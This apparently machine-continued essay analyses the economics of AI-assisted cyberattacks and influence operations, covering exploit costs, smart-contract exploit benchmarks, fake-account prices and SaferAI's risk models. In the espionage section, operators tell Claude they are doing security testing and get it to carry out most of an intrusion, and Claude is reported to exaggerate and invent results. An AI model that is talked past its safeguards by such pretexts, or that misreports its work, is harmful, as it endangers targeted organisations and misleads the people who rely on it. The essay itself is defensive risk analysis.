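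Most of this needed little human help. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Engineers at an AI company aren't typical beginners, but this is much better evidence that exploits now take less skill than anything on the criminal forums. However, the researchers worked with the model to make some of its browser exploits more serious, and the model failed to break into Linux remotely after several thousand scans.

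### What each success cost

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. Pesoli and colleagues read "several dozen" as 24 to 48, which puts the maximum cost per flaw between $417 and $833. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Carlini and colleagues also gave the model 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. They describe two of these exploits in detail. One cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000, and each took less than a day. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, counting them could nearly double the cost per working exploit.

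The Linux exploits gave full control to someone who already had an account on the machine, and they used flaws that had been repaired over a year earlier. A broker's customer wants to break into an up-to-date phone remotely and undetected, using a method nobody else has. The price of the Linux exploits therefore doesn't mean that a $5 million phone exploit now costs $2,000. If AI makes phone exploits easy as well, brokers' offers should fall, which would be better evidence than any benchmark that skill no longer limits attackers.

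Using an exploit against a defended organisation is a separate problem. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model had improved significantly at simulated attacks with many steps. But it couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

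### Flaws that pay out directly

The clearest economic test comes from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency without human involvement. Their code is often public, and a flaw can let an attacker take the money at once. In November 2025, someone used a rounding error to steal more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading service. Researchers can copy a blockchain onto their own machines, let a model attack the copy and count how much simulated money it steals.

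Xiao, Killian and colleagues worked with Anthropic in December 2025 to test AI models on 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten models exploited 207 of them, for $550.1 million in simulated money. Some models' training data may have included accounts of these attacks, so the researchers also looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Three models exploited 19 of those, worth up to $4.6 million.

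These figures are revenue without the cost of searching, because every contract in the set was known to be vulnerable. The most useful part of the study is therefore a search of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, each with at least $1,000 in tradable funds. GPT-5 examined each contract once:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Total cost | $3,476 |
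| Contracts successfully exploited | 2 |
| Total revenue | $3,694 |
| Profit | $218 |

In the profit equation, p is 2 in 2,849 and G is $1,847, so the attacker breaks even if examining a contract costs about $1.30. The model's fees were only eight cents below that. A search that finds two flaws on average will find fewer than two about 41% of the time. Finding only one here would have meant a loss, because even the larger was worth about $2,500, less than the total fees.

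The calculation also leaves out the fixed cost F of building the system and the cost of disposing of stolen cryptocurrency. If the coins sold at a 10% discount, as openly tainted coins can, the $218 profit would become a loss of about $150.

Across four generations of Claude, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. If the cost of the whole search fell as much, the profit would rise to about $2,650. Even if the AI were free, these two flaws would yield at most $3,694. Others were also looking for them, and a real attacker used the smaller one to take about $1,000 four days after the model found it.

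### Newer contract tests

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran an updated test on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since January. With eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next-best model. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, revenue had doubled every 0.7 months.

That doubling time is a poor basis for forecasts. A few high-value contracts make up most of the totals, and in the 2025 test two flaws accounted for 92% of the value. A model that exploits one more contract can therefore seem to have doubled in ability. Mythos Preview has also exploited every contract in the new set, so later models can improve on it only by taking more from each.

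Attackers may not need the best model. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), which uses real blockchain incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 had an exploit score of 42.3% at $4.45 per case, while DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at $0.37. If we treat these scores as success rates and assume that one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable and holds $5,000, DeepSeek would make about $1.50 per contract examined, while Opus would lose about $2.30. Opus is worth its price only after a cheaper method has narrowed the list of contracts, or when the contracts hold much more money.

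Finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate abilities here as well. OpenAI's benchmark EVMbench grades them separately, and OpenAI's researchers concluded that finding the flaw was the main bottleneck. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) casts some doubt on this. Gemini 3 Pro came last at finding flaws but fourth at exploiting them, and the best of 15 setups earned only 61% of the available points for exploitation.

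### Why ordinary software is different

A smart contract combines the last three steps of an attack. The exploit moves the money, the target is reachable by design, and no bank can reverse the payment. The attacker can also see in advance how much a contract holds. Xiao and colleagues found that how much an exploit yielded depended mainly on the contract's holdings and had no meaningful correlation with the complexity of the flaw.

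A flaw in an email server, by contrast, only gives an attacker access to computers. The attacker still has to find something valuable, steal or lock it, and get paid, which may take a money mule or a victim willing to pay a ransom. In the profit equation, AI lowers F, the cost of the exploit, but p and G depend on those later steps.

Attackers can also get in more cheaply by buying access to a company network that has already been broken into. Such access sold for an average of $439 in 2026, so a $2,000 exploit has to open at least five networks to be worth building. Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers use stolen passwords, bribed employees or old flaws when these cost less than a new exploit, so cheaper zero-days matter only once they cost less than the alternatives.

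### Rare programs and individual victims

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* argued in 2025 that cheap AI would spread attacks to software with few users. In its test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each, at a cost of $270. The model flagged 54 possible flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious.

The researchers judged that such an attack wouldn't yet be profitable, and the arithmetic narrowly supports them. The three serious flaws could affect at most 3,000 users, so the attacker would have to make nine cents per user to cover the model's fees. Paying someone $30 an hour to spend half an hour checking each of the 54 reports would raise that to 36 cents. Neither figure includes the cost of exploiting the flaws or collecting any money, but models can now do much of the checking.

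The second half of the argument is that AI lets criminals tailor their attacks to each victim. A model read the published emails of 150 employees of the energy company Enron and correctly inferred that one of them was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $13 per person. In another test, a model used a bank's website to send $500, at a cost of $3. The real bank would have asked the customer for a second confirmation and could probably have reversed the transfer.

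The 2026 models have changed this argument. In 2025 its proponents thought models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, so obscure programs seemed the natural targets. Mythos Preview also finds flaws in popular software, where attackers can still reach far more victims. Obscure programs are now attractive because their flaws often go unfixed. When the researchers reported the flaws in the extensions, only one developer replied and fixed the problem. Xiao and colleagues got no response from the developer of one of their two contracts and found no way to contact the developer of the other.

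### The shortage of repairs

Pesoli and colleagues use "bugonomics" to mean the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They argue that as finding gets cheaper, the scarce resource becomes defenders' capacity to repair. They write the total cost of a defensive search as:

C<sub>total</sub> = C<sub>G</sub> + C<sub>V</sub> + C<sub>I</sub> + C<sub>R</sub> + C<sub>T</sub>

C<sub>G</sub> is the cost of finding possible flaws, C<sub>V</sub> of checking them, C<sub>I</sub> of proving that they matter, C<sub>R</sub> of preparing a repair, and C<sub>T</sub> of reviewing and releasing it. AI has clearly cut C<sub>G</sub>, but the other costs can still be large. If a specialist paid $100–250 an hour took half an hour to two hours to check each of the 112 Firefox reports, checking would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities.

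Pesoli and colleagues count five reports for every vulnerability. That ratio makes the reports sound worse than they were, because Carlini and colleagues say all 112 described real bugs. But a volunteer maintainer still has to read all of them to find the dangerous bugs.

An attacker can skip C<sub>R</sub> and C<sub>T</sub> because they don't need to repair anything. They also need only one good flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose defenders know of 1,000 flaws and repair 100 a month, while attackers independently discover 1% of the unrepaired ones each month. Attackers would then find about 48 flaws before they were fixed. If AI raised the attackers' discovery rate to 5%, they would find about 213. Doubling the speed of repair would cut that 213 to about 115. Using a model to find another 1,000 flaws would only give the defenders more to repair.

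In April 2026, only about a month into the work, Carlini and colleagues reported that developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Anthropic's own checks, meant to avoid flooding developers with reports, caused part of the delay. Mozilla coped much better, with 423 security fixes from all sources that April. It already had paid engineers, automated testing and a system for removing duplicate reports, while many open-source projects have none of these.

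In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about defence in general. They argue that defenders may discover many more problems but still lack the capacity to act on them. AI can also add to that capacity by writing repairs and tests, so the shortage need not be permanent. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on open-source software to pay for the checking and send maintainers finished repairs.

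Rewards for reporting flaws could cover some of the cost. In *BountyBench* (2025), AI agents that cost about $1,175 to run found flaws worth $9,700 in rewards. As with the 405 contracts, the researchers had chosen flaws they knew existed, so the $1,175 leaves out most of the cost of searching. The result does show that an honest finder can be paid without a criminal's cash-out problems. Google paid more than $17 million in such rewards in 2025, over 40% more than the year before.

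### Which flaws attackers used

The best recent figures, published in early 2026, cover 2025, so they provide a baseline for the newer models but don't measure their effect. The security company VulnCheck, cited by Pesoli and colleagues, found 884 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared that year. For 29% of them, attacks began on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue. Attacks on the other 71% began later, when defenders had some warning.

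VulnCheck also counted more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws catalogued in 2025, yet only about 1% of that year's flaws had been used in confirmed attacks by the end of December. Many of the exploits may not work, AI-written fakes are a growing problem, and some attacks go unnoticed. Still, a shortage of exploit code doesn't seem to have kept attackers from using most known flaws.

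Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, and 48% were in products for businesses, where a single break-in can be worth a lot. This is some evidence against the prediction that cheap exploits will lead attackers to target software with few users, at least in the short run. However, a campaign against an extension with 800 users might never appear in such data, so the prediction may be partly right without anyone having noticed.

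The figures support the argument about patching more directly, but that argument also has to account for how long customers take to install patches. A published patch helps attackers because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that turning this information into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks. Suppose it took two weeks and now takes one day. A company that installs patches after 30 days was exposed for 16 days and is now exposed for 29. One that installs them after a week was not exposed before and is now exposed for six days. JadePuffer also got in through a flaw that was already public.

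### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation that used AI for most of these steps. In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases.

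The operators chose the targets and told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

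If people did only the remaining 10–20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. That would be volume uplift for a group that already had the skills and money to build its own control system. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially do the same, but this case doesn't test that. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, so the AI mostly saved labour on known methods. Happe had found the same pattern in earlier reports from AI companies.

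The choice of targets does not support the idea that AI is pushing attackers towards obscure victims, though the attacker was a spy agency, whose interests differ from a thief's. It wanted information, so it did not need to turn break-ins into money and could use ones that would earn a criminal nothing.

Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its output, which reduced the time they saved. If a job once took 100 hours and the AI left ten for people, another ten hours of checking would cut the gain from tenfold to fivefold. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. An exploit is easy to check because it either works or doesn't, but the importance of a stolen document is harder to verify.

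## Influence operations and the price of fake accounts

In a covert influence operation, a sponsor hides its identity while trying to change what people believe or talk about. The sponsor is often a government or a company working for one. Its tools include fake social media accounts, invented experts and websites made to look like news outlets.

A fraudster who spends more than he earns eventually has to stop. An influence operation usually has no revenue, so it has no break-even point and can continue for as long as the sponsor is willing to pay. A better measure than profit is what the sponsor pays for each person it influences:

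cost per person influenced = total cost/(views × share of viewers influenced)

An influence operation needs content, accounts to post it, an audience that sees it, and some effect on that audience. Language models make the content cheaper. But if hardly anyone sees the posts, the operation is limited by distribution, and more content adds little.

### The cost of ten million posts

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared the cost of posts written by people with that of posts drafted by a model and checked by a person. The cost of a human-written post is the hourly wage divided by the number of posts written per hour. Musser used job adverts and press reports about Russian operations to estimate wages of $1.41–9.53 an hour and an output of 5–25 posts an hour, which gives an average of 44 cents a post.

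With a model, the person checks drafts α times as fast as they could write posts. Each draft costs IC to generate, and a share p of the drafts are usable. The cost of a usable post is then:

(w/(αL) + IC)/p

Because a draft costs so little (IC is between 0.06 and 2.4 cents), the model saves money roughly when α, the speed of checking relative to writing, is greater than 1/p, where p is the share of drafts that are usable. For example, if checking is four times as fast as writing, more than a quarter of the drafts must be usable. Musser had no data on how fast propagandists check drafts, so he borrowed a range of 2–10 for α from studies of programmers. On average, the model broke even when 25% of its drafts were usable. At 75%, it saved about $3 million over ten million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

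Models have since become cheaper. Squire's 2026 experiment with a marketplace fraud paid 1.5 cents on average for both sides of a whole conversation, so a tenth of a cent is a reasonable guess for one short post. The table uses the averages of Musser's ranges for everything else:

| Method | Cost of ten million posts |
|---|---|
| People write everything | $4.4 million |
| 2023 model, a person checks every draft | $1.3 million |
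| Free model, a person checks every draft | $1.2 million |
| Current model, a person checks one post in 100 | $19,000 |
| Current model, no checking | $10,000 |

In the 2023 version, checking posts made up almost 90% of the cost, so even a free model would have saved little more. Operators save much more by no longer checking every post. Musser thought most operators would keep a human reviewer, except in campaigns meant only to distract people. Some operators may now be doing without one. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used AI agents to create and run accounts with limited human input.

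Musser also asked whether AI companies could make propaganda more expensive by banning the people who produce it. If the only alternative were human writers, a company would need about a 4% chance of detecting each output to make a propagandist give up a good model. But if an open model were almost as good, the propagandist would switch to it, and bans could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts.

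A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) fits this prediction. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

### What a fake account costs

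Musser left out the cost of accounts, which he thought was often higher than the cost of content. Most platforms send a code by text message to check that a new user has a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers sell these verifications to people who want fake accounts.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek, introduced an index of the prices vendors charge to verify fake accounts. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 vendors, considered the ten with the most web traffic, and excluded some that hid their prices behind a login or seemed to be reselling other vendors' phone numbers. A script collects the remaining vendors' prices and stock every day for each country and platform, and the average price is weighted by stock. These are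 asking prices, so they don't show how many verifications anyone bought.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, over the year to July 2025, verifying a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. But a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most readers noticing where it was registered, so expensive SIM cards in one country do little to protect it from fake accounts registered elsewhere.

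The list price can also understate what a working account costs. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. A buyer charged for failed attempts would pay the first provider nearly five times the list price per working account. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to block.

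The next table combines the index's prices with results from *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a NATO-affiliated study by Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026). They bought likes, comments and followers for their own test posts, identified about 30,000 fake accounts that delivered them, and checked five weeks later which were gone.

| Platform | Phone verification | Ready-made account | Fake accounts removed within five weeks |
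|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 | €0.086 | 39% |
| Instagram | $0.10 | €0.008 | 22% |
| X | $0.10 | €0.013 | 82% |
| TikTok | $0.11 | €0.072 | 4% |

Oddly, a finished account can cost less than the verification needed to create it. Sellers may be getting rid of accounts they have already used for something else, and that earlier use would make the accounts easier to detect.

Fake accounts cost more on messaging apps, at $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suggest that operations need local numbers on the messaging apps because these reveal the country of a user's phone number. That is plausible, but the index doesn't identify the buyers, who could also include fraudsters or ordinary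 political campaigns. The increase is also too small to be much of a deterrent, since 15% adds about $150 to the cost of 1,000 WhatsApp accounts.

New laws have had limited effect so far. Vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications by September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, but vendors in Russia still sold numbers from other countries. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, but it had not taken effect when the University of Cambridge published these figures that December.

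### A network of 1,000 accounts

Suppose a sponsor keeps 1,000 accounts running on X for 50 weeks. Each posts 20 times a day, a quota OpenAI found in the instructions for a real operation, so the network publishes seven million posts. If X removes 82% of the accounts every five weeks, the sponsor needs 8,380 accounts in total. Five people manage the network, each earning $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's wage range. Phones and internet connections cost $2 per account per month. The number of staff and the connection cost are invented.

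| Item | People write the posts | AI writes the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verifications | $840 | $840 |
| Phones and connections | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| Staff who manage the network | $54,700 | $54,700 |
| Writing | $3,080,000 | $7,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,158,540** | **$85,540** |

With AI, writing is only 8% of the network's total cost, so free text would save little more. Verifications are only 1%, which suggests that a shortage of basic accounts doesn't limit an operation like this one.

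The first column overstates what sponsors used to spend, because few would have paid for seven million original posts. A news report cited by Musser put the 2014 budget of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation with 600 employees, at $10 million. Half of that was for cash payments, probably mostly wages. Even if all of those payments had been for writing, free AI text would only have halved the agency's costs.

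The accounts in this example are cheap because they have no followers. If each post got two views, the network would pay about $6 per 1,000 views. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid much less per view by advertising. They bought fake accounts that were ready to run adverts and got 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130, or about €0.63 per 1,000 views. The network would need 15 to 20 views per post to match that price.

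Advertising therefore lets an account that lacks followers reach people, because the platform finds the audience. However, the adverts in this test were not political, and platforms may check political ones more carefully. Only about one view in 1,000 led to a like, so many viewers may have scrolled straight past.

### Who saw the exposed operations

The clearest evidence that a post's reach depends on the account that publishes it comes from a user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The sample is small, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold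 gap.

Large numbers of staff and accounts don't guarantee an audience either. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi was part of an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

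Later cases look similar. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. Most of their posts got little or no response. OpenAI placed both campaigns in the lowest of the six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation's impact. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that posts from a Russian campaign built around a fake think tank also got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000–20,000 followers each.

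Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, tried to reach other people's audiences on X before the 2026 US midterms. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes more than 50 fake personas that published posts and over 1,000 other accounts that reposted them in conversations under politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. The reposting accounts produced about 150,000 reposts in three days, but X soon suspended enough accounts that only about 38,000 remained visible, and the original posts drew little authentic engagement. At average prices, verifying 1,000 accounts on X costs about $100. Because the reposting accounts added no text, a language model would not have reduced the cost of this stage.

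Planting articles in real news outlets seems to have worked better. One operation's Facebook pages in Argentina had only a few hundred followers, and another's most popular page in Africa had about 3,000. Both operations still got articles onto established news sites, which raised them to the fourth category of the Breakout Scale. Many of the African articles appeared under the name of a "Dr Manuel Godsin", but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes Russian and Iranian groups that also used false journalists and a think tank. AI makes it easier to write articles under an invented expert's name, but an editor still has to accept them.

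These cases are not a random sample, because OpenAI can investigate only people who use its products. Operators who run open models on their own computers are harder for it to catch, and successful operations may also be better at hiding. Still, the view counts are evidence that access to a good model is not enough to attract an audience.

### Could AI personas win their own followers?

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that generative AI would have little effect on misinformation because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People can already find plenty of false stories, but most don't seek them out. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have similarly argued that getting false content in front of people is harder than producing it.

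In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could overcome the distribution problem. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a common goal in different styles, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little supervision.

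Such a swarm could first map online communities and find receptive ones. Each persona would then join a community, write in its language and try to win followers. The agents could test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked. They could also like and repeat each other's posts to make an opinion seem widely shared. People often adjust their views to what their peers appear to think. Because every account would write and behave differently, detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts might miss them.

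The researchers describe the harms as conditional and expect them mainly where platforms reward coordinated messages. They acknowledge that the Internet Research Agency achieved little on Twitter in 2016. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and a later study detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The researchers attribute this partly to the limits of operations run by people. A sceptic could equally take it as evidence that strangers are hard to influence, whether people or AI run the accounts.

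Personas need time to win followers, so their reach depends heavily on how long they survive. If the five-week removal rates in the table above stayed constant, about 65% of fake accounts would last a year on TikTok, 8% on Instagram, 0.6% on Facebook and practically none on X. Those rates come from crude accounts that sell likes and comments, so careful personas should last longer. If AI helps them survive much longer, inexpensive writing could gradually win them an audience, and the distinction between content and distribution would become less useful.

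There is little sign of this so far. The operators in the data-centre campaign planned something close to it, with believable everyday personas, backup accounts, advertising and repeated tests of topics, but OpenAI found no evidence that their posts spread beyond the operation's own activity. The fake think tank's Telegram channels came closest to success, but their 20,000 followers may not all be real readers, because sponsors can buy followers.

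Successful swarms would also have to compete with each other and with real users for people's limited reading time, much as the search spammers competed for advertising money.

Some operations may not need human followers. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The articles seem to be meant for collection by programs that gather training text for language models. Doppelgänger's fake articles had also entered Google's index, and Alethea warned that chatbots might cite them. Chatbots' answers are the most plausible way for cheap text to reach people without followers or adverts, but neither example shows how many people received a false answer as a result.

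### Changing minds or changing the subject

There is stronger evidence that AI can persuade people than that it can find an audience. Musser cites an experiment in which articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, changed readers' opinions on political issues. Lightly edited versions were more persuasive than real propaganda. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand as evidence that conversations with a model can shift deeply held beliefs in the laboratory. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

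A persona on X has to get a stranger to answer before a conversation can begin, unlike a laboratory study, where participants have already agreed to read or talk. Suppose the 1,000-account network gets 14 million views, one viewer in 1,000 starts a conversation, and 5% of those people change their minds. The sponsor influences 700 people at about $122 each, ignoring the cost of the conversations. Doubling either the views or the persuasion rate would halve that price. But the persuasion rate can rise at most 20-fold, to 100%, while views differed by a factor of 2,600 between tweets from the same prompt.

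An influence operation may also succeed without persuading anyone. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses a study that followed false stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. A Russian campaign called Storm-1516 had spread the stories, and the study treats the campaign's aim as changing what people talk about. Someone who looks up a false story and rejects it has still spent time on the sponsor's chosen subject. An operation still has to be seen to succeed by that standard.

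## Models that turn AI capability into expected losses

A test of whether AI can write an exploit covers one stage of an attack. Estimating the resulting harm requires combining that stage with all the others. The most detailed public attempt to do this for cybercrime is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The study estimates yearly losses from nine kinds of attack with and without AI.

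### The four factors

Each of SaferAI's risk models multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

In the baseline for ransomware against small firms (75 to 250 employees), ten gangs of about ten people operate. Each gang attacks 200 firms a year through flaws in internet-facing software. An attack succeeds 6.4% of the time, and a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. The expected harm is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

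The probability of success is itself a product. SaferAI takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumes that the attacker must succeed at every step:

P(success) = P(s<sub>1</sub>) × P(s<sub>2</sub> given s<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(s<sub>n</sub> given s<sub>n−1</sub>)

In the ransomware baseline, the gang breaks in 60% of the time, runs its malicious code 50% of the time, gains extra privileges 70% of the time and spreads to other machines 65% of the time. It gets through all four steps in only 14% of attempts. Five more steps, including copying and encrypting the data, lower that to 6.4%.

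Most of the harm is the cost of recovery, about $650,000 per successful attack. Ransoms add $165,000 on average, because SaferAI assumes that 30% of victims pay a $550,000 ransom. The equation measures victims' losses and leaves out attackers' costs. SaferAI used attackers' income only as a check. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before expenses, which SaferAI considered plausible.

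### How modest gains multiply

In this invented example, AI improves each factor by half or less:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per gang | 20 | 26 | 1.3 times |
| Probability of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 times |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 times |
| **Expected yearly harm** | **$40 million** | **$103 million** | **2.6 times** |

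In this example, volume uplift (more attempts) is 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56, and efficacy uplift (a higher chance of success) is 1.5. For target uplift (more valuable or better-defended victims), SaferAI compares attacks on small victims with similar attacks on large ones instead of using a formula.

SaferAI uses logarithms to divide the uplift among the factors, because the logarithms of the individual increases add up to the logarithm of the total. In this example, the logarithm of 1.5 is 43% of the logarithm of 2.57 (the unrounded total), so the higher probability of success accounts for 43% of the uplift.

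A step that AI doesn't improve limits the attack's overall probability of success. Suppose the original 10% arises because the gang breaks in half the time and then gets control of the backups in a fifth of those cases. If AI makes the break-in certain but doesn't help with the backups, the probability of success rises to 20%, which is the most that improving break-ins alone can achieve.

The equation handles fixed capacity less well. Suppose these attacks are thefts, and the harm is the money stolen. AI raises the number of successful attacks from 200 to 468 a year, but the gangs have enough money mules for only 250, so the harm would be $55 million instead of $103 million. To capture this limit, the probability of success would have to fall as the number of attempts rises, but SaferAI treats the factors as independent.

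### From a benchmark score to dollars

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the method in six steps, from choosing the attacks to combining the estimates. The hardest step is linking what AI can do to the four factors, and SaferAI uses two benchmarks for this. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

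SaferAI then asks experts to estimate, for example, how likely a gang would be to spread through a small firm's network if it had an AI that could solve Cybench puzzles up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again.

SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each answer and combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. Each of the many runs uses one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run avoids combining an optimist's estimate for one step with a pessimist's for the next.

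This process is slow, so human experts made estimates only for the attack on small firms. For all nine attacks, SaferAI also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds.

### Nine attacks at two levels of AI

SaferAI compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in late 2025, which scored 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that saturates both benchmarks, meaning it reliably solves all the tasks.

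Late-2025 AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, because AI could already research targets and write personalised emails. The expected harm fell for ransomware against large firms and for espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead these skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the decrease is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed the small chance of very high values and so lowered the average.

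No single factor explained most of the uplift across the nine attacks. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would attract the police.

Ransomware showed no clear target uplift. AI brought in more gangs to attack small firms, but hardly any more to attack large ones. For sabotage of power companies, the number of attackers grew faster for large companies, but the number of successful attacks grew faster for small ones.

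The next table gives the most likely values for small-firm ransomware. The figures with AI come from the simulated experts:

| Factor | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Both benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
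| Victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Multiplying the most likely values, including those for the steps not shown, gives about $104 million a year for the baseline, $258 million for late-2025 AI and $590 million at saturation. The simulation gives lower figures, with a most likely total of $103 million for late-2025 AI and $196 million at saturation, because several factors could be far below their most likely values and one low factor is enough to shrink the whole product. The baseline of $102 million is a simple multiplication, so its closeness to the simulated $103 million doesn't show that AI adds nothing.

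The range of simulated losses is more informative than any single figure. For late-2025 AI, 90% of the simulated totals lie between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. If AI saturates both benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, while saturation roughly doubles the most likely loss. Some of this uncertainty is about ransomware in general, such as how many gangs there are, and affects the estimates with and without AI alike, so the uplift is probably less uncertain than the total, though still very uncertain.

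### Why ransoms barely rise

AI hardly changes the ransom or the share of victims who pay. The human and simulated experts gave similar reasons for this. Gangs already adjust their demands to what a victim can afford, and a larger demand may put a firm with revenue of $10–50 million out of business. Whether a victim pays also depends on its backups, insurance and policies, which the gang's AI can't change.

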